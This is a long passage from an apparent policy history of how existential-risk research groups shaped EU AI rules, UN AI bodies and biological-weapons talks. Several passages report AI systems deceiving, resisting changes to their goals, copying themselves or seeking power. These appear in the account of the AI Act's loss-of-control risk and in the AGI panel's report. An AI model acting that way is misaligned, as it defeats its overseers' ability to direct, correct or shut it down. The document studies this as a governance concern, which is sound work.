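The draft said that the probability of such scenarios might be "very low" but that the potential harm was "very high", and it recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty. FHI and CSER had been making a similar argument to governments since 2014. But the members added a notice that the section was "highly controversial" among them, and asked the public for help.

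The public, which sent more than 500 comments on the draft, was divided too. Smuha describes AGI as the most blatant example of irreconcilable opinions. Loi and colleagues, writing with AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, objected that the draft gave no scientific basis for its long-term concerns. They thought "merely hypothetical ideas" would weaken the respectability of the whole document.

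In the final Guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, the group changed the draft's wording that critical long-term concerns "can be identified" to "can be hypothesised". It moved the examples to a footnote, adding that many people considered them unrealistic, and asked for regular assessments instead of recommending investment in research. Klöver and Fanta reported that the section had "disappeared completely", a slight overstatement, because a short paragraph remained.

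Smuha recalls that members argued about AGI "until the last hour of the last meeting". Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but members disagreed about whether AGI was one of them. The disagreement did not follow the division between industry, academia and civil society. Klöver and Fanta, whose interviews with members fit this account, reported that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in.

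The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had argued for keeping them. He worked on text for the Guidelines with the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, but the group did not use it, according to *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom 2019). Metzinger wrote afterwards that the document's substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". In the same article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

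Tallinn's role is unclear. CSER announced his membership without saying what he had argued for. His seat gave the centre access to the discussion, but those who wanted to name AGI as a risk lost most of the argument.

### The dispute over red lines

Metzinger's better-known complaint was about uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up these "red lines". After several workshops, they proposed four areas:

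- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring citizens, as in China
- automatic identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that hide the fact that they are machines

A leaked early draft listed applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. By December 2018 the group had replaced these red lines with "critical concerns", so much of the softening happened before the official consultation. In slides for a European Parliament event the following March, Metzinger (2019) wrote that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more".

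Metzinger blamed industry. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, had worked to remove the term. The lobbyist declined to comment. Metzinger called the wider practice "ethics washing". Times Higher Education reported that he described it to university leaders as a way to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation.

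Smuha defends the group, whose work she had coordinated. She points out that the final Guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. They also state that if no trade-off is ethically acceptable, developers should not proceed with the system in that form. The group asked the Commission in its second report, in June 2019, to explore binding rules for the critical concerns.

Later events partly support both of them. Binding rules followed the voluntary ones, but only after five years. The AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by police and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It excludes military AI, so it does not cover autonomous weapons.

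### What CSER asked for

Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER responded to the consultation on the expert group's draft guidelines, which listed "robustness" and "safety" as separate requirements of trustworthy AI. In *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft*, they compared an AI system to a bridge, which has to withstand attack and also be safe for the people who use it. They wrote that the two "work best as stand-alone requirements". But the group merged them into "Technical robustness and safety", one of the seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

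Avin and Belfield also proposed more than a dozen practical methods, mostly from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Some were technical, such as mathematical proof that a system will behave as intended, and security features built into AI chips. Others were practices for developers, such as assessing the risks of research before publishing it, or letting customers use a model without seeing its technical details. They even suggested it might be appropriate to monitor the hardware, data and talent that go into AI, as inspectors monitor nuclear material.

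At least two of Avin and Belfield's suggestions match the final Guidelines, which recommend red teams and protection for whistleblowers. They had described both as missing from the draft. But red teams were already common in computer security, and Loi and colleagues had also asked for whistleblower protection. CSER may have helped to get both measures included, though they might have been included anyway.

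CSER's submission discussed cybersecurity and good engineering but did not mention AGI, although the centre studies human extinction and the group had asked specifically for views on long-term risks. Avin and Belfield may have deliberately concentrated on what the group would accept, or they may have expected Tallinn to handle the subject from inside. The submission did not help the members who were trying to keep the section.

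### Testing the claim about the White Paper

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out plans for possible legislation. It proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses of AI in sectors such as health care, transport and energy. The requirements covered data quality, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and human oversight. Independent centres would test systems before they went on sale.

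In its 2021 submission about CSER, the University of Cambridge claimed "significant influence" on the White Paper. The expert group did offer a route for such influence. The European Commission lists the White Paper among the initiatives that used the group's recommendations as a resource, and many of the White Paper's requirements resemble the group's seven. But the group had 52 members and drew on hundreds of comments, and CSER's own contribution was small. According to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two of the group's ethicists did not think the Commission had listened even to the group.

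CSER's later advice helps show how much it had influenced the White Paper, because it identifies what the White Paper left out. In June 2020, Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) strongly supported the plan in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* and asked the Commission not to "water it down". They also asked it to add security to its main list of concerns, to require records of the computing power used to build a system, and to cover companies that supply multi-purpose AI to others. If CSER had significantly influenced the White Paper, more of these ideas would probably have been in it already. The White Paper did require systems to resist attacks, which CSER had wanted, but so had the expert group. Private conversations may also have mattered, but the published documents do not show that CSER's influence was significant.

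The 2020 response looks more impressive in hindsight. The table compares six of its proposals with the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

| CSER's proposal in 2020 | Position in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Duties for suppliers of multi-purpose AI | Yes, for providers of general-purpose models |
| Records of computing power | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Records of incidents | Partly: providers must report serious incidents |
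| More than two levels of risk | Yes |
| Independent tests for all high-risk systems | Mostly no: many providers can assess their own systems |
| No exemption for systems already in use | Mostly no: many older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly |

This record is better evidence that Belfield and colleagues anticipated the law than that they caused it. For example, they credited Germany's Data Ethics Commission with the idea of several risk levels. They had put most emphasis on independent testing, because they thought companies should not be "marking their own homework", but they largely failed to secure it. GovAI answered the same consultation in more general terms. In its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, GovAI supported careful management of AI but warned that rules had to be proportionate and flexible.

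### FLI and the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal based most duties on a system's intended purpose, so software for screening job applicants would face strict rules but a spam filter would not. This approach worked badly for models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write adverts, summarise medical notes or help to screen applicants. A small company that built a recruitment tool on such a model would be responsible for its safety, while the model's developer might have no duties, even though only the developer knew how the model had been trained.

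Belfield and colleagues had made this point a year earlier. They expected AI to become more general and argued that the multi-purpose component might be exactly the part that needed testing. FLI raised the same issue in a position paper in August 2021 and made it a priority in Brussels. It asked lawmakers to include general-purpose systems in the Act, give their developers some of the duties, and strengthen the rules against manipulation. Unlike CSER, which had answered consultations, FLI had staff who followed the bill through the Parliament and the Council. It also ran a website and newsletter about the Act that people outside the field used.

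General-purpose AI entered the negotiations in November 2021, but not as FLI wanted. Slovenia, which held the Council presidency, proposed an article that would largely exempt such systems from the Act unless somebody gave them a high-risk use. In May 2022 France, which had taken over the presidency, proposed instead that developers whose systems might end up in high-risk uses should meet some of the requirements for providers of high-risk systems. The Council adopted a version of this on 6 December 2022, leaving the Commission to settle the details later.

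The member states accepted the principle of regulating general-purpose AI only six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too soon for the product to have had much effect on their decision. The case for FLI's influence is strongest in the months before the release, when few other groups were giving the subject as much attention. But even then, officials could see the gap in the Commission's proposal for themselves, and companies that built on other firms' models had a commercial reason to want it closed.

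ChatGPT made lawmakers willing to regulate AI more broadly. The Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on every developer of a "foundation model", its term for a large model that others can adapt, even if nobody used the model for something high-risk. In March 2023, FLI had published its letter calling for a pause in AI training. A dozen members of the Parliament who were working on the Act responded in April with their own letter. They rejected some of FLI's more alarmist statements but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention, and called for a global summit. Their letter is good evidence that FLI affected the agenda, though ChatGPT had already put AI on front pages across Europe.

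Other campaigners wanted the same articles for different reasons. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a US research group concerned with the power of technology companies, published a brief opposing an exemption for general-purpose AI. Its more than 50 signatories included Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the best-known critics of the existential-risk movement. They were worried about discrimination, privacy and companies passing their responsibilities to customers. BEUC also pressed for rules.

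Opposition came from both industry and governments. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. FLI campaigned against the proposal alongside academics and civil society groups, and the negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached on 8 December.

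This chronology supports FLI's modest claim that it "helped shape" the Act, but not a claim that the Act would have lacked rules on general-purpose AI without FLI. By the end of 2023 the Parliament was committed to those rules, and so were groups that shared almost none of FLI's views about extinction.

### The systemic-risk rules

Since 2 August 2025, every developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Lighter rules apply to some open-source models.

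The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk, specific to the most capable models, that could spread widely and seriously affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold, while one with 400 billion needs about 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it.

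Regulators can apply the threshold before anyone has used the model, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small model that is trained well may be more capable than a large one trained inefficiently. The Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue against that classification.

A developer in this class has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then:

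- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

These duties do not mention human extinction. The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law, do refer to problems of control and alignment with human intent, and to models that copy themselves or train other models. The expert group had put these concerns in a footnote.

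The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The experts listed possible causes, including deception, self-improvement and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

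For each risk, a signatory to the code decides in advance what level would be unacceptable. It tests the model for dangerous abilities and tendencies, assesses how they could lead to harm, and adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable. If it cannot reduce the risk to that level, it should not release the model. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In most cases, outside evaluators should also test the model. Much still depends on the signatory's judgement, since the code does not set a numerical limit on the chance of losing control.

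The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's effect on how companies treat loss of control will depend on whether the AI Office uses these new powers.

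### Does this work draw attention from present harms?

AlgorithmWatch continued to object to long-term concerns after the 2019 consultation. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that long-term risks matter, but criticises how longtermists and effective altruists reason about them. By that reasoning, if preventing extinction would allow a trillion future people to live, a 1 per cent chance of preventing it would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. No case of discrimination or surveillance could outweigh that figure, even though the 1 per cent is only somebody's opinion.

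They add that treating AGI as inevitable leaves citizens to discuss how to control it, not whether companies should build it. They also argue that a focus on distant catastrophes suits AI companies because research on them does not threaten current profits. They name FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations and say that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. However, their most specific example of access comes from the United States, where a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy worked for a senator. They do not identify an EU rule on present harms that legislators weakened because of FLI.

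Defenders of the centres can reply that the two kinds of concern often lead to the same requests. Belfield and colleagues asked the Commission for a moratorium on facial recognition in public places and warned about biased hiring and badly paid workers behind supposedly automated services. FLI and Gebru's allies both wanted to place duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and those duties could cost the companies money.

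In 2025 two political scientists, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. People who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the idea that the public can care about only one of them. The experiments did not test how concern about existential risk affects the way regulators divide their limited time or foundations their limited budgets.

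The changes between drafts of the code of practice support AlgorithmWatch's concern better than its own examples do. The first draft, from November 2024, listed both large-scale discrimination and loss of control as systemic risks. The final version requires every signatory to assess four risks, which include loss of control but not discrimination. Signatories must still consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide that a particular threat is not a systemic risk.

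## Advising the United Nations on catastrophic risk and AI

In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged governments to prepare for existential risks and proposed new institutions to help them. Toby Ord of FHI was one of the outsiders who had advised him. Three years later, member states warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" in the opening lines of their Pact for the Future, but they dropped or weakened most of the institutions he had proposed. They did more on AI, creating a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments, though neither deals mainly with catastrophe.

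Outside experts have three main ways to advise the UN. The Secretary-General can appoint them to an advisory body, officials can commission papers from them, and they can respond to consultations. All three usually produce a document whose content UN staff or the advisers control. But only the 193 member states can create a new intergovernmental body or take on commitments, and their diplomats negotiate those texts line by line. An idea therefore has to appeal first to UN staff and then to governments with very different interests.

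One researcher in the field said in 2021 that people from FHI, CSER and FLI had been talking to the relevant UN staff for more than five years. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of Bostrom at the UN in October 2015, and the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report* included Ord's *Existential risks to humanity* (2020).

### Existential risk in *Our Common Agenda*

In 2020, the UN's 75th year, member states asked Guterres for recommendations on current and future challenges. He replied with the UN report *Our Common Agenda* (2021). He wrote that Covid-19 had exposed serious gaps in international cooperation, and that governments could not ignore them if they wanted to be ready for "more extreme, or even existential, threats".

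His main discussion of these threats takes up five of the report's 131 paragraphs. He wrote that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to make itself extinct, and that new technology, climate change and diseases from animals had added to the danger. He wanted better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks but thought governments should act without waiting for them. Nobody knows whether the next disaster will be a pandemic, a war, a biological attack or a technology gone wrong, so he also wanted preparations that would help in any of these cases.

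The centres had been making much the same case. Elsewhere in the report, Guterres used their vocabulary more loosely, calling the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale "an existential risk to humanity". Disinformation might make a catastrophe harder to prevent, but it would not by itself meet any of the centres' definitions of existential risk.

Six of his proposals concerned major risks or future generations:

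- a UN report on global risks every five years
- an Emergency Platform, a procedure for bringing together governments, companies and experts in any sufficiently severe global crisis
- a Futures Lab to assess the long-term effects of major policies and help report on catastrophic risks
- a Special Envoy to represent the people expected to be born over the coming century
- a new role for the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to independence and has been inactive since 1994, as a forum acting for future generations
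- a Declaration on Future Generations, setting out what living people owe them

He also suggested a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on the internet and digital technology. Among other things, it could promote regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values".

### What Ord contributed

Ord made two main points to the UN, that "future generations" does not simply mean young people and that international institutions should address risks worse than Covid-19, up to and including existential ones. In line with both points, Guterres discussed young people and future generations separately and treated the pandemic as a warning of worse to come.

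Ord also helped with a paper that fed into the report. In *Future Thinking and Future Generations*, Steven and Francuz (2021) thanked him for his time and expertise, along with Tildy Stokes of the APPG for Future Generations and a member of staff at the Global Challenges Foundation. They also credited discussions with five named staff in Guterres's office with strengthening the paper. They linked to the Cambridge students' paper that had led to the APPG when describing how national bodies for future generations had fared. Their paper came out in November 2021, two months after Guterres's report, so readers cannot tell from the final version which ideas Steven and Francuz gave his staff and which his staff gave them.

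Steven and Francuz had different priorities from FHI's. They gave most attention to development, education and good government in poorer countries, because they calculated that 85 per cent of those yet to be born this century will live in Africa or Asia, and only 8 per cent in countries that are now rich. They noted that extreme risks outside the environment had been neglected "despite their potential for catastrophic or existential impacts", but this was a small part of their argument.

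Most of the institutions that Guterres proposed were not Ord's ideas. The Special Envoy built on a 2013 proposal by the previous Secretary-General, and earlier UN leaders and commissions had suggested reviving the Trusteeship Council. The consultation also drew ideas from many other people, with one online exercise alone producing more than 520 proposals from over 1,750 participants in 147 countries. Ord wrote on Twitter that he had "never imagined" seeing so many proposals on future generations and existential risk in a single UN report, which suggests that most of them were not his.

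Ord's influence is more plausible on the range of disasters that Guterres considered. A UN report on future generations could easily have covered only climate change, debt and schooling. Ord had recently published a book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, and had urged the UN to consider threats of that size. But other researchers had also raised the subject. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, both from New Zealand, had published a paper on the UN and existential risks in 2020. The pandemic had also made the argument easier to accept.

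Elsewhere in the UN system, the footnotes to the United Nations University's *Human Proof Our Global Governance System* cite Ord's *The Precipice* and the paper he wrote with Hillerbrand and Sandberg on mistakes in calculations of very small risks.

### What governments kept

Guterres wanted a Summit of the Future in 2023, but it did not take place until September 2024, which gave researchers time to suggest wording. In January 2023, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2023), which Ord co-wrote, offered advice on the proposed declaration. Guterres issued his own policy brief, *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (United Nations, 2023), two months later. His staff could have used the Oxford paper, but he had already called for a declaration in 2021, so the paper could at most have affected the declaration's content.

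World leaders adopted the Pact on 22 September 2024, together with the Digital Compact and the Declaration. According to UN News' *Pact for the Future* (2024), they did so by consensus, despite a late amendment from Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others. The amendment would have stressed non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and in effect played down the role of civil society, which includes groups such as FLI. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Russia's delegate complained that states had promised to agree on the text by consensus beforehand and had not done so.

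The phrase "catastrophic and existential risks" remained in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* through all this. One version, apparently an early draft, warned of "a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The adopted text, in *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), is slightly stronger, calling the risks "rising" and attributing many of them to "the choices we make". But a few paragraphs later it describes poverty as "the greatest global challenge".

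The institutions did less well.

| Proposal in 2021 | What governments agreed in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Declaration on Future Generations | Adopted |
| Special Envoy | They "take note" of the proposal |
| New role for the Trusteeship Council | Not among the Pact's 56 actions |
| Emergency Platform | A promise to strengthen the response to "complex global shocks" |
| Regular report on global risks | A general promise of "stronger anticipatory risk analyses" |
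| Futures Lab | General support for foresight across the UN |
| Digital Compact covering AI | Adopted, with an objective on governing AI |

"Taking note" of a proposal is about the weakest response diplomats can give short of ignoring it. Guterres could still set up a Futures Lab or publish a report on his own authority, but he could not turn the Trusteeship Council into a forum for future generations.

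The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist", which makes the distinction Ord had wanted. Governments did not keep to this distinction in the Pact, whose chapter on "Youth and future generations" contains four actions, all about children and young people. The Declaration's 13 commitments cover subjects from peace and education to migration and the return of cultural property, but none mentions existential or catastrophic risk.

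The closest it comes is a promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges". The governments also agreed to review their progress at a high-level meeting during the General Assembly's 83rd session, which begins in September 2028, but no government has to show that it has taken any specific action before then.

### The review for the disaster-risk office

CSER worked more directly with the UN's disaster officials. From 2021 it ran an expert group of researchers and policymakers on how the world should govern global catastrophic risks. According to CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR*, the group met monthly, held two workshops and involved more than 30 organisations. CSER says that members went on to work with the disaster-risk office, the Secretary-General's office and the UN University, but it doesn't say what changed as a result. In February 2023, eleven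 members of the wider project, including Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN, published a report called *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023).

The disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies, then commissioned an introductory review of the subject from Sundaram and Mani, two of CSER's staff. The review was meant to inform a briefing note on hazards that could become catastrophic or existential. CSER was already a partner in that project, so the officials did not choose it in an open contest. The briefing note came out in 2023, so the published review, which is dated May 2025 and cites work from that year, came too late to inform it. Officials may have seen an earlier version.

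Sundaram and Mani told the UN that governments deal with these risks one hazard at a time. International law covers several of the hazards but often lacks any means of enforcement. Even for biological weapons and nuclear war, where the rules are relatively well developed, Sundaram and Mani could not tell whether anyone was planning for the most extreme scenarios. They found it almost impossible to say who would be responsible in a global catastrophe. They saw a particularly large gap in AI governance.

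They were also cautious about the field's best-known numbers. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, including one in ten from AI. Sundaram and Mani reported the criticism that such figures are subjective and can lead people to neglect a risk. For example, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes at one in 10,000, while Mani and a colleague had argued that the risk of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century might be as high as one in six. The two figures are not directly comparable, because civilisation might recover from such an eruption. But disaster officials have to plan for both kinds of eruption, and seeing only the smaller number would badly mislead them.

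Their most encouraging example was asteroids. After recommendations from a UN committee in 2013, space agencies and astronomers set up one network to track dangerous asteroids and another to plan how to deflect them. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, with more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. That probability prompted the tracking network to share information with governments and organise further observations, which had ruled out a collision by April 2025. Asteroids are an easy case, since astronomers can measure the danger and no company or army gains by increasing it.

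### The advisory body on AI

FLI became involved in the UN's work on AI through an earlier plan, the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which Guterres published in 2020 based on the advice of a panel he had appointed in 2018. FLI became the civil-society "champion" for the panel's recommendation on AI, alongside the governments of France and Finland. The recommendation was that AI systems should be explainable, humans should remain accountable for them, and machines should not make life-and-death decisions. FLI was already campaigning on the last of these. A champion could consult others and suggest ways to carry out the recommendation, but had no authority over governments.

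Guterres also said in the roadmap that he would set up an advisory body on AI. He appointed one in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. He asked it to examine AI's opportunities and risks and recommend how the world should govern the technology.

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from 33 countries, drawn from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. OpenAI and Microsoft each had an executive on it. Other members included Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and FLI, and Virginia Dignum, who had reportedly opposed the warning about AGI in the EU's draft guidelines. As in Brussels, Tallinn was one member among many, and the published documents do not show what he argued for.

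The members published an interim report in December 2023, two months after they started. They proposed principles for governing AI and listed jobs for international institutions, but left open which institutions should do them. They then asked for comments and received more than 250 written submissions. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute published one of these, Saad's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*. Ord and others had discussed it with Saad or commented on it. Anyone could submit comments, so a submission by itself is weak evidence of influence.

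In May 2024 the UN's technology office surveyed about 350 AI experts from 68 countries for the final report. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become much more serious or widespread within 18 months. Roughly three quarters worried about damage to the reliability of information, and a similar proportion about unequal control of the technology. Loss of human control over autonomous systems appeared as an example under one of the 14 types of risk on the questionnaire. The office invited its respondents rather than sampling at random, so the results describe that group and not the field as a whole. The 18-month horizon also favoured familiar harms over ones that depend on future systems, much as the two-year window had done in the UK's risk assessment.

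The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Pact. The members made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a regular policy dialogue between governments
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build skills and capacity
- a global fund for AI
- a global framework for AI data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

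None of the seven recommendations is specifically about losing control of AI. The fund, the network and much of the data framework are meant to help poorer countries use AI. Near the end of the report, the members recalled speaking to people who feared even human extinction and others who expected enormous benefits, and admitted that they did not know which future was more likely.

They also considered recommending an international AI agency, an idea FLI had paid researchers to study, but decided against it for now. They wrote that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

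### Neglect of catastrophe, or a fair balance?

Some of the strongest critics of this balance were former presidents of the General Assembly. Meeting in Seoul in 2024, their council listed the advisory body's recommendations among several international efforts on AI that had concentrated on "narrower forms" of the technology, and saw "a lack of similar attention to AGI". On this view, the UN had spent a year on a subject that some of its own advisers considered a possible cause of extinction, and had then put off creating the one institution that could have restrained the companies. The advisers set no clear test for when the risks would be serious enough to justify an agency, and by the time everyone agreed that they were, it might be too late to negotiate one.

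The members still had good reasons for their choice. They looked at seven recent international initiatives on AI governance and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none. None of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. For most UN member states, the immediate problem was having no say over AI and little access to it, and a body that served all states could hardly treat this as a side issue. Poor countries were also unlikely to support a powerful agency if they expected its rules to keep them behind.

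The balance therefore seems reasonable for the recommendations on money and skills, since no other international body was giving most of these countries a voice. It is harder to defend for the agency, because the advisers could have recommended studying in advance how it would work, which would have cost little and taken nothing from the fund.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments took up the first two recommendations almost at once, agreeing in the Global Digital Compact to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Negotiators then spent most of a year on the details, which the General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025.

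The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They must produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do, and they cannot cover military uses of AI. Those limits make the panel similar to the one behind the *International AI Safety Report*, except that the UN panel answers to the whole UN and covers the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

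Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members in early 2026, including Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Assembly approved them in February by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the panel went well beyond the UN's proper role. American opposition mattered more than a single vote because most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, but the panel can publish its findings without American approval.

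The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs of each session write a summary, but participants do not negotiate binding commitments. The Dialogue gives the panel's scientists a regular audience and the 118 countries outside the other initiatives a place to speak.

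The advisory body deserves much of the credit for the design of these institutions, but the centres' contribution is harder to identify. Scientists and diplomats had been comparing AI with climate change for years, and the UN's climate panel was an obvious model for a scientific body on AI. Tallinn may have argued for such a body, but so did many people with no connection to existential-risk research.

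### The former presidents' panel on AGI

The former presidents who had complained about neglect of AGI set up their own panel of experts. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), a blog post that quotes the panel's mandate and report at length, lists nine members. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a futures-research group, chaired the panel. The other members included Tallinn and two computer scientists known for their warnings about advanced AI, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel presented its report in Bratislava in April 2025, and the report became public that May.

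They wrote that AGI might arrive within the decade and that nobody building it had a reliable way to control it. They argued that AI systems were already behaving deceptively and that more capable ones might seek power to achieve their goals, whatever people intended. They also warned about weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and the concentration of wealth and power. The last danger they listed was the loss of AGI's benefits, which was also a reason to act.

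They asked the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI and consider four measures. The first was an observatory to track progress and give early warnings, which could draw on the new scientific panel. The second was an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy. The third was a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves details for later, to define levels of risk and "red lines" that developers must not cross. The fourth was a quick study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, perhaps similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The advisory body had not recommended this preparatory work.

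Tallinn served on both bodies, which reached very different conclusions about what was urgent. The choice of members and the wording of the mandates explain much of the difference. Guterres had asked 39 people to consider everything from opportunity to risk. The former presidents chose nine and told them to concentrate on AI that did not yet exist and to "stress the urgency" of acting soon. The panel could hardly have concluded that AGI was a minor problem. Its report is useful for its proposals and reasoning, but it is not independent evidence that experts in general shared the panel's alarm.

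The panel also had much less official standing than its connection with the UN might suggest. The council consists of former Assembly presidents, and it can advise the current president but not commit any government. dw2 supports the panel's proposals but doubts the Assembly will ever give the subject enough attention. A treaty or an agency would need the cooperation of the countries where companies are building the most advanced AI, and in 2026 the United States voted against even a scientific panel with no regulatory power.

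## Diplomacy on biological and autonomous weapons

Any one government can block a decision in the main talks on biological and autonomous weapons, which are held in Geneva, whereas a majority of states can pass a resolution in the UN General Assembly. Researchers from FHI and CSER brought specialist knowledge to the talks on biological weapons, which a treaty has banned since 1975. FLI used open letters and films to campaign for a new treaty on autonomous weapons. By late November 2026, neither set of talks had produced a new binding rule.

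### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bars its 189 member states from developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. It bans any germ or toxin of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes cannot justify, rather than listing specific germs, so it also covers organisms that nobody could have engineered when governments wrote it.

Whether work breaches the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its intent. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine or to fill a bomb, and for much of the time the work looks the same. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, attributes the convention's lack of a verification system to the difficulty of proving intent. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention.

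Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, routine inspections and inspections on demand. The United States rejected it in 2001, saying that it would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The talks then stopped because any agreement required consensus.

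A text is adopted by consensus if no state objects to it, even if some dislike it. Richard Guthrie, who has written daily reports on the convention's meetings since 2006, thinks this rule caused the protocol to fail. In CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), he writes that without the rule the other countries could have carried on without the Americans, as a number of delegates wanted.

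Since 2006 the Biological Weapons Convention has had a small support unit in Geneva, which organises meetings and collects the information that governments volunteer about their laboratories. The unit had three permanent posts until 2022, when member states added a fourth. Its funding has been precarious. Member states at one point owed the convention almost $190,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)*, and UN rules did not allow meetings or new staff contracts until the money arrived.

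### The McDonald's comparison

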